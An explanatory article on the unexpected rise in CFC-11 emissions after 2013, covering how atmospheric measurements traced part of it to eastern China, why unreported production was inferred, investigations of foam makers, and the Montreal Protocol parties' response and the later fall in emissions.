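Rigby and colleagues estimated that eastern mainland China emitted 6.4 ± 1.2 Gg of CFC-11 a year in 2008–2012 and 13.4 ± 1.7 Gg a year in 2014–2017. Most of the increase of 7.0 ± 3.0 Gg a year came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The researchers found no evidence of a significant increase in any other country in eastern Asia, or in other parts of the world with suitable measurements. Stations in North America and Europe showed the gradual decline that scientists had expected everywhere.

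Errors in a transport model can be hard to detect from the measurements. If the model mixes air too quickly, for example, its simulated peaks are too low and the inversion overestimates emissions as a result. The team therefore used two transport models and four inversion systems. Hu and colleagues give the full range of estimates from this study and a later one of the same region as 5 to 13 Gg a year for the earlier period and 12 to 20 Gg a year for the later one. Each range is about as wide as the increase between the periods, but the two barely overlap. As with the global figures, the change is more certain than the level, because a model that always mixes too quickly distorts both periods in the same direction.

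The winds alone are unlikely to explain the taller peaks. The transport model calculates a separate footprint for each measurement, so it allows for more frequent winds from China, which would have brought more polluted air to the stations even with constant emissions. For the winds to be the explanation, the model's weather would need a new error that began in about 2013 and later shrank, because the emissions estimates fell again. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) puts the region's emissions at 5.0 ± 1.0 Gg in 2019, using measurements from the same two stations.

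Gosan's measurements don't always identify a source so clearly. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* applies four inverse methods to measurements of HCFC-141b, another foam-blowing chemical. Global emissions rose by 3.0 ± 1.2 Gg a year between 2017 and 2020. Emissions from eastern China rose by an estimated 1.0 Gg, but the range ran from a fall of 2.9 to a rise of 3.8, so the region could have accounted for all of the global increase or none of it. The estimated increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China was larger, at more than twice its standard deviation.

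### How much of the global rise came from China

China's share is the regional increase divided by the global one, so it depends on which network's global figure is used. The regional increase of 7.0 Gg a year is 64 ± 32 per cent of the 11 Gg rise implied by AGAGE's data, and 41 ± 20 per cent of the 17 Gg rise implied by NOAA's. Rigby and colleagues summarised this as "at least 40 to 60 per cent", which roughly reflects the two central values but leaves out their margins. With one standard deviation either way, the range would run from about 20 per cent to more than 90.

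The share could be higher than the central values because the region covers only about 35 per cent of China's population. The HCFC-141b study defines eastern China as Anhui, Beijing, Hebei, Jiangsu, Liaoning, Shandong, Shanghai, Tianjin and Zhejiang, and notes that Gosan has little sensitivity to western China. An increase in Sichuan or Guangdong could therefore have gone unnoticed. But emissions are unlikely to have risen equally per person throughout the country, because the national increase would then be 20 Gg a year, more than either network's estimate for the whole world.

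By the central estimates, the origin of 4 to 10 Gg of the yearly increase is still unknown. Hu and colleagues looked for it using NOAA's regular measurements and air samples from two series of research flights over the Pacific and Atlantic, in 2009–2011 and 2016–2018. They estimated that Asia accounted for 86 per cent of the global rise (range 59 to 115). A share above 100 per cent means that emissions fell elsewhere. Within Asia, they divided the increase as follows:

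| Region | Increase in emissions (Gg a year) | Range of best estimates | Range including the error of each inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperate eastern Asia | 4 | 2 to 8 | −3 to 12 |
| Temperate western Asia | 10 | 6 to 13 | −3 to 24 |
| Tropical Asia | 10 | 5 to 14 | −2 to 22 |
| All of Asia | 24 | 18 to 28 | 8 to 39 |

These figures suggest that temperate eastern Asia, which includes eastern China, contributed only 15 per cent of the global rise. The choice of dates explains part of the conflict with Rigby and colleagues. The flights took place near the lowest and highest points of global emissions, so the global rise between them was larger, at 29 Gg a year. An increase of 7 Gg a year in eastern China would be 24 per cent of that, within Hu and colleagues' range of 6 to 34 per cent.

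Gosan and Hateruma provide better evidence for eastern China than the flights do, because the peaks close to a source are 10 to 100 times larger than the traces left in remote air. Over the Pacific, the average excess of CFC-11 above the background grew by only 0.2 to 0.3 ppt between the two series of flights. Hu and colleagues found that readings from NOAA's laboratory instruments differed by 0.7 to 0.9 per cent, or about 2 ppt, on the same flasks. They corrected for this difference, which was several times larger than the growth itself, and NOAA's separate surface programmes recorded similar growth.

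The evidence for sources in western and tropical Asia comes mainly from this remote air, because those regions have few long records. Hu and colleagues could cite only one earlier estimate for India, about 1 to 3 Gg a year from the north and centre of the country, based on measurements in June 2016. All 23 of their inversions showed emissions increasing in both temperate western Asia and tropical Asia, but neither increase was statistically significant once they included the error of each inversion. They could rule out the Southern Hemisphere as the main source, because the gap between northern and southern concentrations had widened.

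### How precisely the method can locate a source

Inversions of the two stations' data can distinguish provinces such as Shandong and Hebei, with some blurring between them, but cannot identify a town or factory. Plumes from neighbouring cities merge over the hundreds of kilometres to Gosan, and small errors in the simulated wind shift the apparent source. The 40 to 60 per cent share is for all of eastern mainland China, although some summaries have assigned it to Shandong and Hebei alone.

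The location of the sources also helped. The research team wrote in Dialogue Earth that the origin would have remained unknown if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south in China, or in an unmonitored region such as India, Russia, South America or most of Africa. The result therefore shows that emissions rose in a region the stations happened to cover, but it cannot rule out increases elsewhere.

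Even a perfect map of emissions would not necessarily show which plant made the CFC-11. Adcock and colleagues report that about 4 per cent of the chemical escapes immediately when manufacturers blow appliance foam with it, and about 25 per cent when they blow spray foam. A foam maker in Shandong could have bought its CFC-11 from another province or from abroad. The foam site would then account for most of the measured emissions, while a chemical plant with few leaks might be almost undetectable from Gosan.

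### Samples from Taiwan and from inside China

Gosan and Hateruma are both outside China, so measurements at other sites are a useful check. Adcock and colleagues collected 135 air samples in Taiwan in the springs of 2014 to 2018, when winds often arrive from the Chinese mainland. They divided the surrounding area into 15 regions and compared the CFC-11 in each sample with the time its air had spent over each region. The correlation was 0.495 for their East China region, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and below 0.3 for every other region.

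This evidence supports eastern China as the source but does little to show which provinces were responsible. The researchers' East China region included Shandong and the industrial area around Shanghai, but not Hebei. They also tried to identify the industry responsible by comparing CFC-11 with simulated carbon monoxide from various activities. Carbon monoxide from burning farm waste had the highest correlation, slightly above that from homes, solvents and industry. Farm fires do not emit CFC-11, so the correlation is presumably due to farms, houses and factories occupying the same densely populated plain.

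To calculate emissions, they used the ratio between gases. If CFC-11 and another gas rise and fall together in the samples, and someone has already estimated emissions of the other gas, then:

CFC-11 emissions = other gas's emissions × ratio of the peaks × ratio of the molecular weights

The estimate of CFC-11 emissions based on four reference gases was 19 ± 5 Gg a year for 2014–2018. This was 7 ± 5 Gg a year higher than published estimates for 2008–2011, an increase equal to 50 ± 40 per cent of the global rise.

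The result agrees closely with that of Rigby and colleagues but is not fully independent of it. The air samples are new, and the estimates for HCFC-22 and dichloromethane came from industry data, but those for carbon tetrachloride and chloroform came from inversions of measurements at Gosan. The Taiwan samples begin only in 2014, so the estimate of lower emissions before the rise comes entirely from other studies, including Rigby and colleagues'. The study is therefore a better check on the level of emissions after the rise than on the rise itself.

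Huang, Zhang and Xue (2021), in *Constraining Emission Estimates of CFC-11 in Eastern China Based on Local Observations*, report readings from five sites in Shandong between 2012 and 2018. At three rural sites, CFC-11 was 17 to 23 per cent above the level at Mauna Loa. On Mount Tai and on an island in the Bohai Sea, the excess was greater when the air had crossed the part of the Shandong Peninsula where manufacturers make polyurethane foam. This is finer detail than Gosan can provide, and it fits the suspicion that the gas came from foam blowing. Huang and colleagues used the ratios of CFC-11 to other gases to estimate that eastern China emitted 14.7 ± 4.3 Gg a year in 2014 and 2017–2018. They caution that this may be an upper limit, because the ratios are probably higher in Shandong, the province with the most CFC-11, than across the wider region.

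*Airborne Observations of CFCs Over Hebei Province, China in Spring 2016* (2021) reports a median of 281 ppt of CFC-11 in 27 aircraft samples, about 50 ppt above the background. The slides *Trace Gas Observations from Small Research Aircraft over the Mid Atlantic States* trace the elevated air to Shandong and Inner Mongolia. Inner Mongolia is not among the nine provinces and cities in the HCFC-141b study's eastern region. The slides also give a measurement uncertainty of 20 per cent, about as large as the typical excess, and report several samples below the background. The measurements confirm that CFC-11 was unusually high over the region in 2016, but they are too few and too imprecise for an emission estimate.

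The table compares the estimates for eastern China or the nearest equivalent.

| Study | Where the air was sampled | Period | Emissions (Gg a year) | Increase since about 2010 (Gg a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigby and colleagues | Gosan and Hateruma | 2014–2017 | 13.4 ± 1.7 | 7.0 ± 3.0 |
| Adcock and colleagues | Taiwan | 2014–2018 | 19 ± 5 | 7 ± 5 |
| Huang and colleagues | Shandong | 2014, 2017–2018 | 14.7 ± 4.3 | no estimate |
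| Hu and colleagues | Remote air over the oceans and North America | 2016–2018 | 14 (9 to 22) | 4 (−3 to 12) |

All four levels agree within their margins of error. Only the stations at Gosan and Hateruma have frequent measurements near the source from both periods, so the evidence for an increase in this region still depends heavily on them.

Researchers have since run inversions for other gases using stations inside China. *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China* uses nine China Meteorological Administration sites, spread from the far north-west to the south. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* describes two sites in Zhejiang that are more sensitive than Gosan to emissions from eastern China. Such networks could detect sources that Gosan cannot, but the Zhejiang measurements of 2021 and 2022 came too late to record the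 CFC-11 rise.

### Testing the method with a known release

Studies that agree may still be wrong because they share an error. A stronger test is to release a known amount of a gas and see whether distant measurements give the correct figure. *Effective realization of abatement measures can reduce HFC-23 emissions* describes an experiment in the Netherlands that used a known release in a slightly different way. In the summer of 2022, Rust, Vollmer and colleagues released a tracer, HFC-161, at controlled rates 22 kilometres from a tall measuring tower at Cabauw. The release point was beside a Teflon factory that emits HFC-23, according to analytica-world's *Greenhouse gas HFC-23*. HFC-161 was suitable because it is not normally present in the air and breaks down within weeks.

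The two gases travelled to the tower in the same wind, so the ratio of their masses on arrival gave the ratio of their emission rates. For example, if twice as much HFC-23 as tracer arrived, the factory was emitting HFC-23 twice as fast as the researchers were releasing the tracer. This calculation doesn't need simulated winds, which are the largest source of error in an inversion, but it still assumes that the two plumes mixed in the same way.

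The experiment can also be used to check a transport model. Rust and colleagues published the tracer concentrations divided by the release rate. This ratio directly measures the sensitivity that an inversion normally takes from its model. Anyone can simulate the same weeks at Cabauw and compare the values. A good match would increase confidence in the model's treatment of a single source over 22 kilometres of flat country. It would be much weaker evidence that the model can handle CFC-11 from many scattered sites that travels several hundred kilometres, partly over sea, to Gosan.

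Researchers using a tracer must also know where the suspected source is and work close to it, so the technique is suitable for checking a declared factory but of little use for finding a hidden one. AlphaGalileo's *Novel measuring method for gas emissions* reports plans to apply the technique to all of Seoul, where emissions would come from many places, as they did in eastern China.

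## Why the emissions pointed to unreported production

The bank of CFC-11 in old foam and equipment was still legally releasing tens of gigagrams a year, so the rise in emissions alone did not prove a breach of the Montreal Protocol. Before researchers could argue that someone was making CFC-11 again, they had to show that the bank was an unlikely source of the extra gas.

### How fast the old stock would have had to leak

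The usual test compares a year's emissions with the size of the bank:

release fraction = emissions from the bank in a year ÷ size of the bank

The bank grows with production and shrinks as the gas escapes or as someone destroys it:

bank next year = bank this year + production − emissions − destruction

Montzka and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that the bank held 1,420 Gg in 2008, mostly in foam. If governments reported production correctly and all emissions came from the bank, its size in other years can be calculated from yearly production and emissions. The table below shows the results, using the paper's three-box emissions. It leaves out destruction because governments had reported destroying only 16 Gg since 1998.

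| Year | Bank at the start of the year (Gg) | Emissions (Gg) | Release fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1,637 | 54.4 | 3.3% |
| 2008 | 1,420 | 54.9 | 3.9% |
| 2012 | 1,206 | 50.9 | 4.2% |
| 2014 | 1,097 | 68.9 | 6.3% |
| 2016 | 963 | 68.0 | 7.1% |

The release fraction more than doubled in 14 years, with most of the increase after 2012. If it had stayed at 3.3 per cent, the shrinking bank would have emitted about 36 Gg in 2016. Measured emissions were 68 Gg, about 32 Gg higher. That gap is more than twice the 13 Gg rise in emissions because emissions should have been falling as the bank shrank.

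Montzka and colleagues repeated the calculation with atmospheric lifetimes from 43 to 67 years and still found that the release fraction had to roughly double. They also allowed for the possibility that changes in air circulation accounted for half of the apparent rise. In the hand calculation, halving the rise gives a release fraction of 6.2 per cent in 2016. The increase before 2013 is less certain, because the team's later correction for circulation raised the emissions estimated for the early 2000s. The release fraction therefore probably started higher than 3.3 per cent.

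It seemed unlikely that old foam had suddenly begun to leak much faster. Demolition releases CFC-11 from foam in buildings, but buildings reach the end of their lives over decades, so Montzka and colleagues expected any increase to be small and gradual. They also expected it to begin in the developed countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but emissions from the United States fell between 2008 and 2014.

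Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 were another possible legal source, because they can produce some CFC-11 by accident. The researchers expected the amounts to be fairly small and the plants to capture most or all of the CFC-11 for recycling or destruction.

The regional figures made old foam an even less likely source. Rigby and colleagues estimated that eastern mainland China emitted 56 ± 7 Gg between 2014 and 2017, while an existing estimate put the bank for all of China at 54 Gg in 2013. About a quarter of the national bank would have had to escape each year from a region with roughly a third of the population. Any increase in leakage from ageing buildings and refrigerators should also have been spread roughly in line with population, but most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei.

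The parties to the treaty asked their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), a body of technical and industry experts, to examine possible sources. TEAP (2019) modelled how much foam each region had installed, how long it stayed in use and when owners would dismantle it. The panel concluded that existing foam was unlikely to have caused the unexpected emissions in any region, and that leakage could not account for them even under its most extreme assumptions.

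### How well anyone knows the size of the bank

Nobody can measure the bank directly. One common method adds up all reported production and subtracts all the emissions inferred from air measurements (Lickley, 2022). The result is a fairly small difference between two large totals. According to UNEP's *CFC-11*, the world made about 10,000 Gg of the gas before 2010, and about 1,500 Gg of that is still in foam, chillers and landfills. If factories made 5 per cent more than governments reported, the bank could be 500 Gg, or a third, larger. Lickley warns that uncertainty about banks "undermines international efforts to evaluate global compliance" with the treaty.

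Leakage rates are also uncertain. TEAP found that published rates for foam implied losses of less than 1.5 per cent a year, while air measurements implied 3 to 4 per cent, even in regions where manufacturers had probably not used CFC-11 for decades. The panel suspected that shredding and crushing foam before disposal explained part of the difference.

Megan Lickley's team addressed both problems in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* (2020). The team treated past production, leakage and bank size as uncertain and used atmospheric measurements to narrow the plausible values. It estimated that the banks of CFC-11 and of the refrigerant CFC-12 were larger than international assessments had suggested, and large enough to account for much of the current emissions of both.

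This objection is serious for any argument based on the level of emissions, because a larger bank can emit the same amount at a lower release fraction. It is weaker against the argument based on the rise. If the bank held 2,000 Gg in 2008 instead of 1,420, the release fraction would be 2.8 per cent in 2012 and 4.4 per cent in 2016. Both values look more ordinary, but the fraction still rises by about half in four years, compared with two thirds for the smaller bank. Even if the bank were so large that emissions barely depleted it, the release fraction would have had to rise by a third, because emissions rose by a third between those two years.

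A larger bank therefore doesn't explain the sudden change unless something else also changed, such as a wave of demolition or a new way of disposing of foam. TEAP looked for such a change in how countries treated large quantities of old foam and found no evidence of one. The fall in emissions in 2019 also counts against old foam as the main source, since a factory can stop using CFC-11 within months, while foam already in walls continues to leak. Researchers still disagree about how much old stock contributed.

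A much larger bank of CFC-11 in China could mean that assumptions about past use and leakage were wrong, but it could also mean that some past production was never reported. Enlarging the bank to explain the emissions may therefore only move the unreported production to an earlier date.

### The missing CFC-12

A more specific objection is that one might expect secret production of CFC-11 to leave extra CFC-12 in the air as well, because plants usually produced the two together. Factories normally make CFC-11 by reacting carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride, which replaces one of the molecule's four chlorine atoms with fluorine. If the reaction continues and replaces a second chlorine atom, the product is CFC-12.

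Montzka and colleagues found that the global decline in CFC-12 continued much as before, with nothing like the sustained slowdown in CFC-11. This difference helped to rule out changes in atmospheric circulation as the whole explanation, but it also makes it harder to explain how anyone was making the CFC-11.

TEAP answered that a plant's operators can choose the mix of CFC-11 and CFC-12. They can adjust it to make almost entirely CFC-11, and the panel estimated that the most likely production methods would yield between zero and 30 per cent CFC-12 in the combined output. A plant making 50 Gg of CFC-11 a year would therefore also make between zero and about 21 Gg of CFC-12. If it made almost none, there would be nothing to detect. Larger amounts would have to go somewhere, and TEAP thought it unlikely that refrigeration companies had returned to using CFC-12 on any significant scale.

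The panel could not settle the matter by modelling CFC-12. The modelled emissions were consistently lower than those inferred from atmospheric measurements, so a gap did not by itself show that anyone was making more CFC-12.

The researchers who use the Gosan and Hateruma measurements later found, in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals*, that CFC-12 emissions from eastern China had been higher than expected after 2013 and had fallen a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did. This order makes sense if CFC-12 escaped mainly from the chemical plants, while much of the CFC-11 escaped later, when foam makers used it. A regional excess like this can be too small to stand out in the global trend.

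A later study by Lickley's team also reported unexpected CFC-12. According to Cooling Post, the team compared total emissions over three years with those expected from banks and found an excess on the order of 20 Gg for both CFC-11 and CFC-12. This is only partial support, because the calculation depends on the level of emissions, and therefore on the assumed lifetime of each gas. The lack of a clear global rise in CFC-12 suggests that any new plants were making mostly CFC-11.

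### What foam makers told investigators

Evidence from factories appeared within weeks of the 2018 paper. In a 24 June article for *The New York Times*, *In a High-Stakes Environmental Whodunit, Many Clues Point to China*, Chris Buckley and Henry Fountain linked the emissions to Chinese factories that made or used CFC-11 for foam.

In July 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, published *Blowing it*, for which researchers posed as buyers and spoke to producers and traders. EIA obtained evidence from 18 companies in 10 provinces that they used CFC-11 in foam for buildings and appliances, including moulded panels and spray foam. Company executives described the practice as common throughout the industry and gave lower price and better quality as their reasons.

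The interviews also showed how CFC-11 reached the factories. UPI (2018) describes a "white agent", a ready-made ingredient for polyurethane foam that contains CFC-11 along with flame retardants and other additives. Suppliers sell such mixtures so that foam makers do not have to blend the chemicals themselves. TEAP pointed out that a supplier could mislabel a mixture, so the foam maker might not know what it contained. The companies EIA contacted generally did know, and an EIA campaigner told UPI that they were "quite blasé" about confirming it.

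Statements to a supposed customer are weak evidence on their own, because a seller may exaggerate or just agree with the buyer. EIA therefore obtained foam samples from companies it had investigated and sent them to an independent laboratory. EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* reports that the tests confirmed the foam contained CFC-11.

The samples show that manufacturers were using the banned chemical, but not how much. EIA reported that more than 85 per cent of the companies it surveyed confirmed using CFC-11, but it had not chosen them at random, so the percentage does not apply to Chinese foam makers in general. EFCTC, a trade body for European fluorocarbon producers, shared the concern about illegal production in China but wanted further investigation before anyone attributed the emissions to fairly small foam businesses.

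TEAP arrived at the same industry another way, by asking who would have a reason to buy CFC-11. Aerosol makers had cheaper hydrocarbons. Makers of flexible foam, the kind in cushions, had dichloromethane, which is also very cheap. Only a few CFC-11 chillers were still running, and the panel saw no technical or economic reason to return to CFC-11 in solvents or tobacco processing.

Makers of rigid insulating foam had a motive to return to CFC-11. Many had switched from it to HCFC-141b, a less damaging chemical that the treaty also restricts. The phase-out of HCFC-141b began to limit supplies in 2013, about when CFC-11 emissions rose, and HCFC-141b prices increased. A factory could switch back with the same equipment and only small changes to its recipe. TEAP's foam specialists received a copy of an offer to sell CFC-11 at 2,200 dollars a tonne and saw others online. The panel judged it "likely"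 that manufacturers had resumed using newly made CFC-11 in rigid foam.

### Why production was larger than the extra emissions

Rigid foam insulates because it traps the blowing gas in small closed bubbles, so most of the CFC-11 that a factory buys leaves inside the foam. TEAP estimated that for every 1,000 tonnes that escape during manufacture, at least 3,000 tonnes stay in the foam. At that ratio, an extra 13 Gg of emissions from manufacturing implies at least 52 Gg of production.

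The amount of production needed to explain the emissions depends heavily on the type of foam. Adcock and colleagues' figure of 25 per cent immediate loss for spray foam gives the same 52 Gg a year. With their figure of 4 per cent for appliance foam, the same emissions would require 325 Gg a year, nearly as much as the whole world made at the peak in the 1980s. Refrigerator factories alone are therefore an implausible source, and at least part of the CFC-11 must have gone into something that leaks more.

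Emissions also rise as the new foam accumulates. The table shows a hypothetical industry that uses 50 Gg a year for six years and then stops. A quarter escapes during manufacture, and each year 3 per cent of what was in the foam at the start of the year leaks out.

| Year | Production (Gg) | Escapes during manufacture (Gg) | Leaks from the new foam (Gg) | Total emissions (Gg) | Left in the new foam at year's end (Gg) |
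|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 50 | 12.5 | 2.2 | 14.7 | 109.2 |
| 6 | 50 | 12.5 | 5.3 | 17.8 | 208.8 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 202.5 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 154.0 |

After six years the industry has used 300 Gg of CFC-11, but only 91 Gg has reached the air. Air measurements during those six years would detect the breach but account for less than a third of the CFC-11. Emissions fall by almost two thirds as soon as production stops, then decline slowly for decades.

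TEAP compared many such scenarios with the measured emissions. In its 2019 report, the most likely one required 40 to 70 Gg of new production a year from 2012 onwards. UNEP gives the panel's later estimates:

| Period | Unreported production (Gg a year) |
|---|---|
| 2007–2012 | 10 to 40 |
| 2013–2018 | 40 to 70 |
| 2019 | 15 to 40, possibly including recent stocks |

Estimated unreported production from 2007 to 2019 totals 320 to 700 Gg, roughly one or two years of world production at its peak. The limits are close to the sums of all the low values and all the high values. The earlier starting date of 2007 follows from the same reasoning as the release fractions. Emissions before 2013 were fairly steady when they should have been falling, and some new production would explain the difference. The estimate for those years is less certain than the one for after 2012 because it depends more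 on the size of the bank and the level of emissions.

UNEP estimates that the illegal production added about 300 Gg of CFC-11 to the bank, an increase of 20 per cent. EIA (2023) cites an estimate that 120 to 440 Gg reached the air between 2012 and 2019. The rest will continue to leak from buildings and landfills unless someone recovers and destroys it.

### Who could have made that much

Production on this scale needs a large supply of carbon tetrachloride, about 1.12 tonnes for each tonne of CFC-11 by molecular weight. TEAP estimated the need at 45 to 120 Gg a year. The low figure assumes 40 Gg of CFC-11 and no CFC-12, and the high figure assumes 70 Gg of CFC-11 and the maximum share of CFC-12. Chemical plants unavoidably produce carbon tetrachloride when they make chloroform and dichloromethane, and the panel estimated that these plants could have supplied up to 305 Gg in 2016 beyond existing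 local commitments. Only China had enough spare capacity in such plants for large-scale production of CFC-11, although factories in the European Union could make more carbon tetrachloride by another process.

The panel considered 22 ways to make CFC-11 and thought two were the most likely. Very small plants with minimal equipment would be easy to hide and could make a low grade that was good enough for foam, but reaching 50 Gg a year would take a great many of them. A large existing factory for HCFC-22 or HFC-32, another refrigerant, could make that much after some modification. After receiving more information from governments, however, the panel downgraded the HCFC-22 route because official compliance monitoring made it unlikely, and kept it on the list only because it was technically feasible.

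In customs records and seizures, TEAP found no sign of significant illegal trade in CFC-11 or carbon tetrachloride between countries. This fits production and use within one country, but undetected smuggling would leave the same record. Three years after the first scientific report, EIA judged that the cases Chinese enforcement had uncovered still did not explain the scale of the emissions.

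## What governments did, and what the monitoring network missed

CFC-11 emissions began to rise in about 2013, but governments did not make their first joint decision about it until November 2018. By the end of 2019, emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level. Detecting the rise took up most of the time between its start and its end.

| Date | Event | Time since the start of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
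| 2015 | Australian scientists warn their government of a rise | 2 to 3 years |
| May 2018 | Montzka's team publishes the global rise | 5 years 4 months |
| November 2018 | The treaty's parties adopt a first decision | 5 years 10 months |
| May 2019 | Rigby's team traces part of the rise to eastern China | 6 years 4 months |
| November 2019 | The parties adopt a second decision | 6 years 10 months |
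| February 2021 | Two studies report that emissions have fallen | 8 years 1 month |

### Why the rise took five years to establish

Some scientists had noticed a problem before 2018. Krummel, Dunse and colleagues (2019), in *Eastern China pinpointed as source of rogue ozone-depleting emissions*, mention a 2014 study in which researchers first deduced that global emissions had stopped declining in 2002. In 2015, scientists at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, used AGAGE measurements to advise the Australian government that emissions had risen significantly since 2011, but they could not explain the rise.

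Part of the delay was unavoidable, because shifting winds in the stratosphere can make the estimate for a single year 5 to 15 Gg too high or too low. Suppose these errors are independent from year to year and the average before the rise is known exactly. The number of years needed before a rise is twice as large as its error is then:

years needed = (2 × error in one year ÷ size of the rise)²

One year of measurements is enough to detect a rise of 13 Gg if the yearly error is 5 Gg. It takes three years if the error is 10 Gg, and six if it is 15 Gg. The wait may be somewhat shorter, because the winds reverse every two to three years and the errors partly cancel. But scientists had not yet worked out how large the errors were. Judging by the titles of two conference talks in 2016, Montzka's team was still considering whether changes in atmospheric transport or loss might explain the uneven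 decline.

The largest jump in estimated emissions came in 2014, and the 2018 paper used measurements up to mid-2017, so the researchers had about three and a half years of data on the higher emissions. Final analysis, peer review and publication took most of another year.

The regional finding came a year after the global one, although most of its measurements already existed. AGAGE network instruments measure the air every two hours, and the pollution peaks at Gosan and Hateruma had been growing since 2013. Someone who suspected eastern China could have started the analysis well before 2018. Presumably few people had a reason to, since reported production was close to zero and the stations measure dozens of other gases. The global result gave researchers a reason to focus on CFC-11.

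Scientists detected the later fall in emissions much faster. Montzka and colleagues submitted their paper about it on 1 July 2020, about two years after the difference between the hemispheres began to shrink, and the journal published it online the following February. The fall was easier to establish because it was steep, at three times its standard deviation within a single year. By then, the team also had a method to correct for the winds, and scientists at both networks were watching for a change.

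### What the parties decided

The parties met in Quito six months after the 2018 paper. In *Decision XXX/3*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, they expressed "serious concern" and asked two of the treaty's three expert panels to investigate. The Scientific Assessment Panel was to review the measurements and models, which led to the report by Chipperfield and colleagues. TEAP was to examine where the gas might have come from. The parties also asked any government with relevant technical information to submit it by 1 March 2019.

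The decision requested all parties to make sure that the phase-out of CFC-11 was being enforced, and to inform the Secretariat of any "potential deviations from compliance" that could have contributed to the emissions. It does not mention China.

By the next meeting, in November 2019, the study of eastern China had appeared. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3* is more detailed but still names no country. It asks any party that learns it has exceeded its CFC-11 limit to send an explanation "without undue delay". It reminds parties to correct their Article 7 reports when they obtain new data and to report all production, including unintended production. It also encourages them to keep feedstock chemicals, such as carbon tetrachloride, from reaching illegal CFC-11 plants.

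The parties asked TEAP further questions, including whether production figures for hydrogen fluoride and carbon tetrachloride could help explain the emissions. Making CFC-11 requires both chemicals, so a surplus of either might be a sign of unreported CFC-11 production. The parties also asked the scientific panel to identify gaps in atmospheric monitoring and suggest ways to alert governments to unexpected emissions earlier, using preliminary evidence.

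Neither decision finds that a party broke the treaty or refers a party to the Implementation Committee, which reviews compliance. Neither indicates that the parties used the formal non-compliance procedure against China. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental negotiations, lists the CFC-11 emissions and the committee's recommendations as separate items at the Quito meeting. The 2019 decision notes a committee paper on ways to deal with illegal production, but the paper concerned the problem in general.

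American scientific institutions were more direct. CIRES, a research institute run jointly by NOAA and the University of Colorado, called the case the "first known substantive violation" of the treaty, while NOAA called it an "apparent violation".

The way the treaty measures compliance probably made a formal case difficult. The committee normally judges a country by its own figures, and reported world production was almost zero, so there was no large excess to question. Air measurements showed that emissions from part of China had risen, but not how much CFC-11 anyone had made or where. The 2019 decision relied on governments to declare that they had exceeded a limit, the same self-reporting that had failed to reveal the production.

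### What China accepted and what it disputed

China began inspecting factories in late 2018, before the regional study linked the emissions to Shandong and Hebei. Montzka and colleagues describe further inspections in 2019 and a broad plan to strengthen enforcement. According to the German science news service idw, Chinese authorities confirmed at the meetings of the parties in both years that inspectors had found some banned ozone-depleting substances. They reported arrests, seizures of material and the demolition of production facilities.

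The Chinese government accepted that illegal activity existed, but the amounts it reported were very small compared with those inferred from atmospheric measurements. The trade publication HVAC&R News reports in *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* that the environment ministry disputed the findings about eastern China. The ministry still agreed to set up a monitoring network and increase penalties for companies caught making the chemical.

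Production could have been large even though inspectors found little. They may have missed plants, and operators who expected a visit had time to stop work and remove the evidence. Later measurements also suggest a large source. Annual CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 10 Gg lower in 2019 than in 2014–2017, which is hard to explain unless someone in the region had stopped making or using large amounts of the chemical.

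The difference between the inspections and the air measurements remained unexplained. In July 2021, EIA (2021) told a working group of the parties that the exact scale of the emissions and the size of the remaining bank were still unknown.

### How far emissions fell

In February 2021, two papers in *Nature* reported the fall. One covered the world, and the other, from the team using the Gosan and Hateruma measurements, covered eastern China. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) gives the main results of both.

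| Emissions (Gg a year) | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| During the rise | 69 ± 10 (2014–2018) | 15 ± 4 (2014–2017) |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5.0 ± 1.0 |
| Fall by 2019 | 17 ± 7 | 10 ± 3 |

As with the rise in emissions, the size of the fall is better known than the emission levels themselves. The fall is also visible in the measured concentrations, without any emissions model. The concentration of CFC-11 declined by an average of 0.5 per cent a year in 2014–2018, and by late 2019 and early 2020 it was declining by 1.0 per cent a year, faster than in any year since regular measurements began in the 1970s.

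The 7.2 Gg for eastern China in 2008–2012 differs from the 6.4 ± 1.2 Gg that Rigby and colleagues published in 2019 for the same years. The later study re-estimated the whole series from 2008 to 2019. As the example with two stations showed, the estimated level depends on the transport model and the prior, so a new calculation can shift many years at once. The estimate for 2014–2017 was also revised upward, from 13.4 to about 15 Gg, while the rise between the periods remained about 7 Gg. The change in the baseline is therefore more likely to reflect the method than new knowledge about emissions in those years, and at 0.8 Gg it is smaller than either study's margin of error. The fairest comparison for 2019 is with the same study's 7.2 Gg, which puts emissions 2.2 Gg lower than before the rise, only slightly more than the combined margin of 1.8 Gg.

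A return to the level of 2008–2012 does not prove that all illegal production had stopped, because emissions should have kept falling after 2010 as the old bank emptied. At 2 per cent a year, the rate of decline in the corrected estimates for 2002–2012, they would have fallen from 56 Gg in 2010 to about 47 Gg in 2019, which is 5 Gg below the measured 52 Gg. Using several assumptions of this kind, Montzka and colleagues estimated the 2019 excess at 2 to 24 Gg. TEAP's inventory model implies a substantially larger excess, because in that model emissions from the bank halve once reported production ends.

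Some of the excess would have come from foam that manufacturers had already made with illegal CFC-11. The researchers estimate that unreported production had added 90 to 725 Gg of CFC-11 to the world's foam by the start of 2020. The range is wide because little is known about how much was produced and which kinds of foam it went into.

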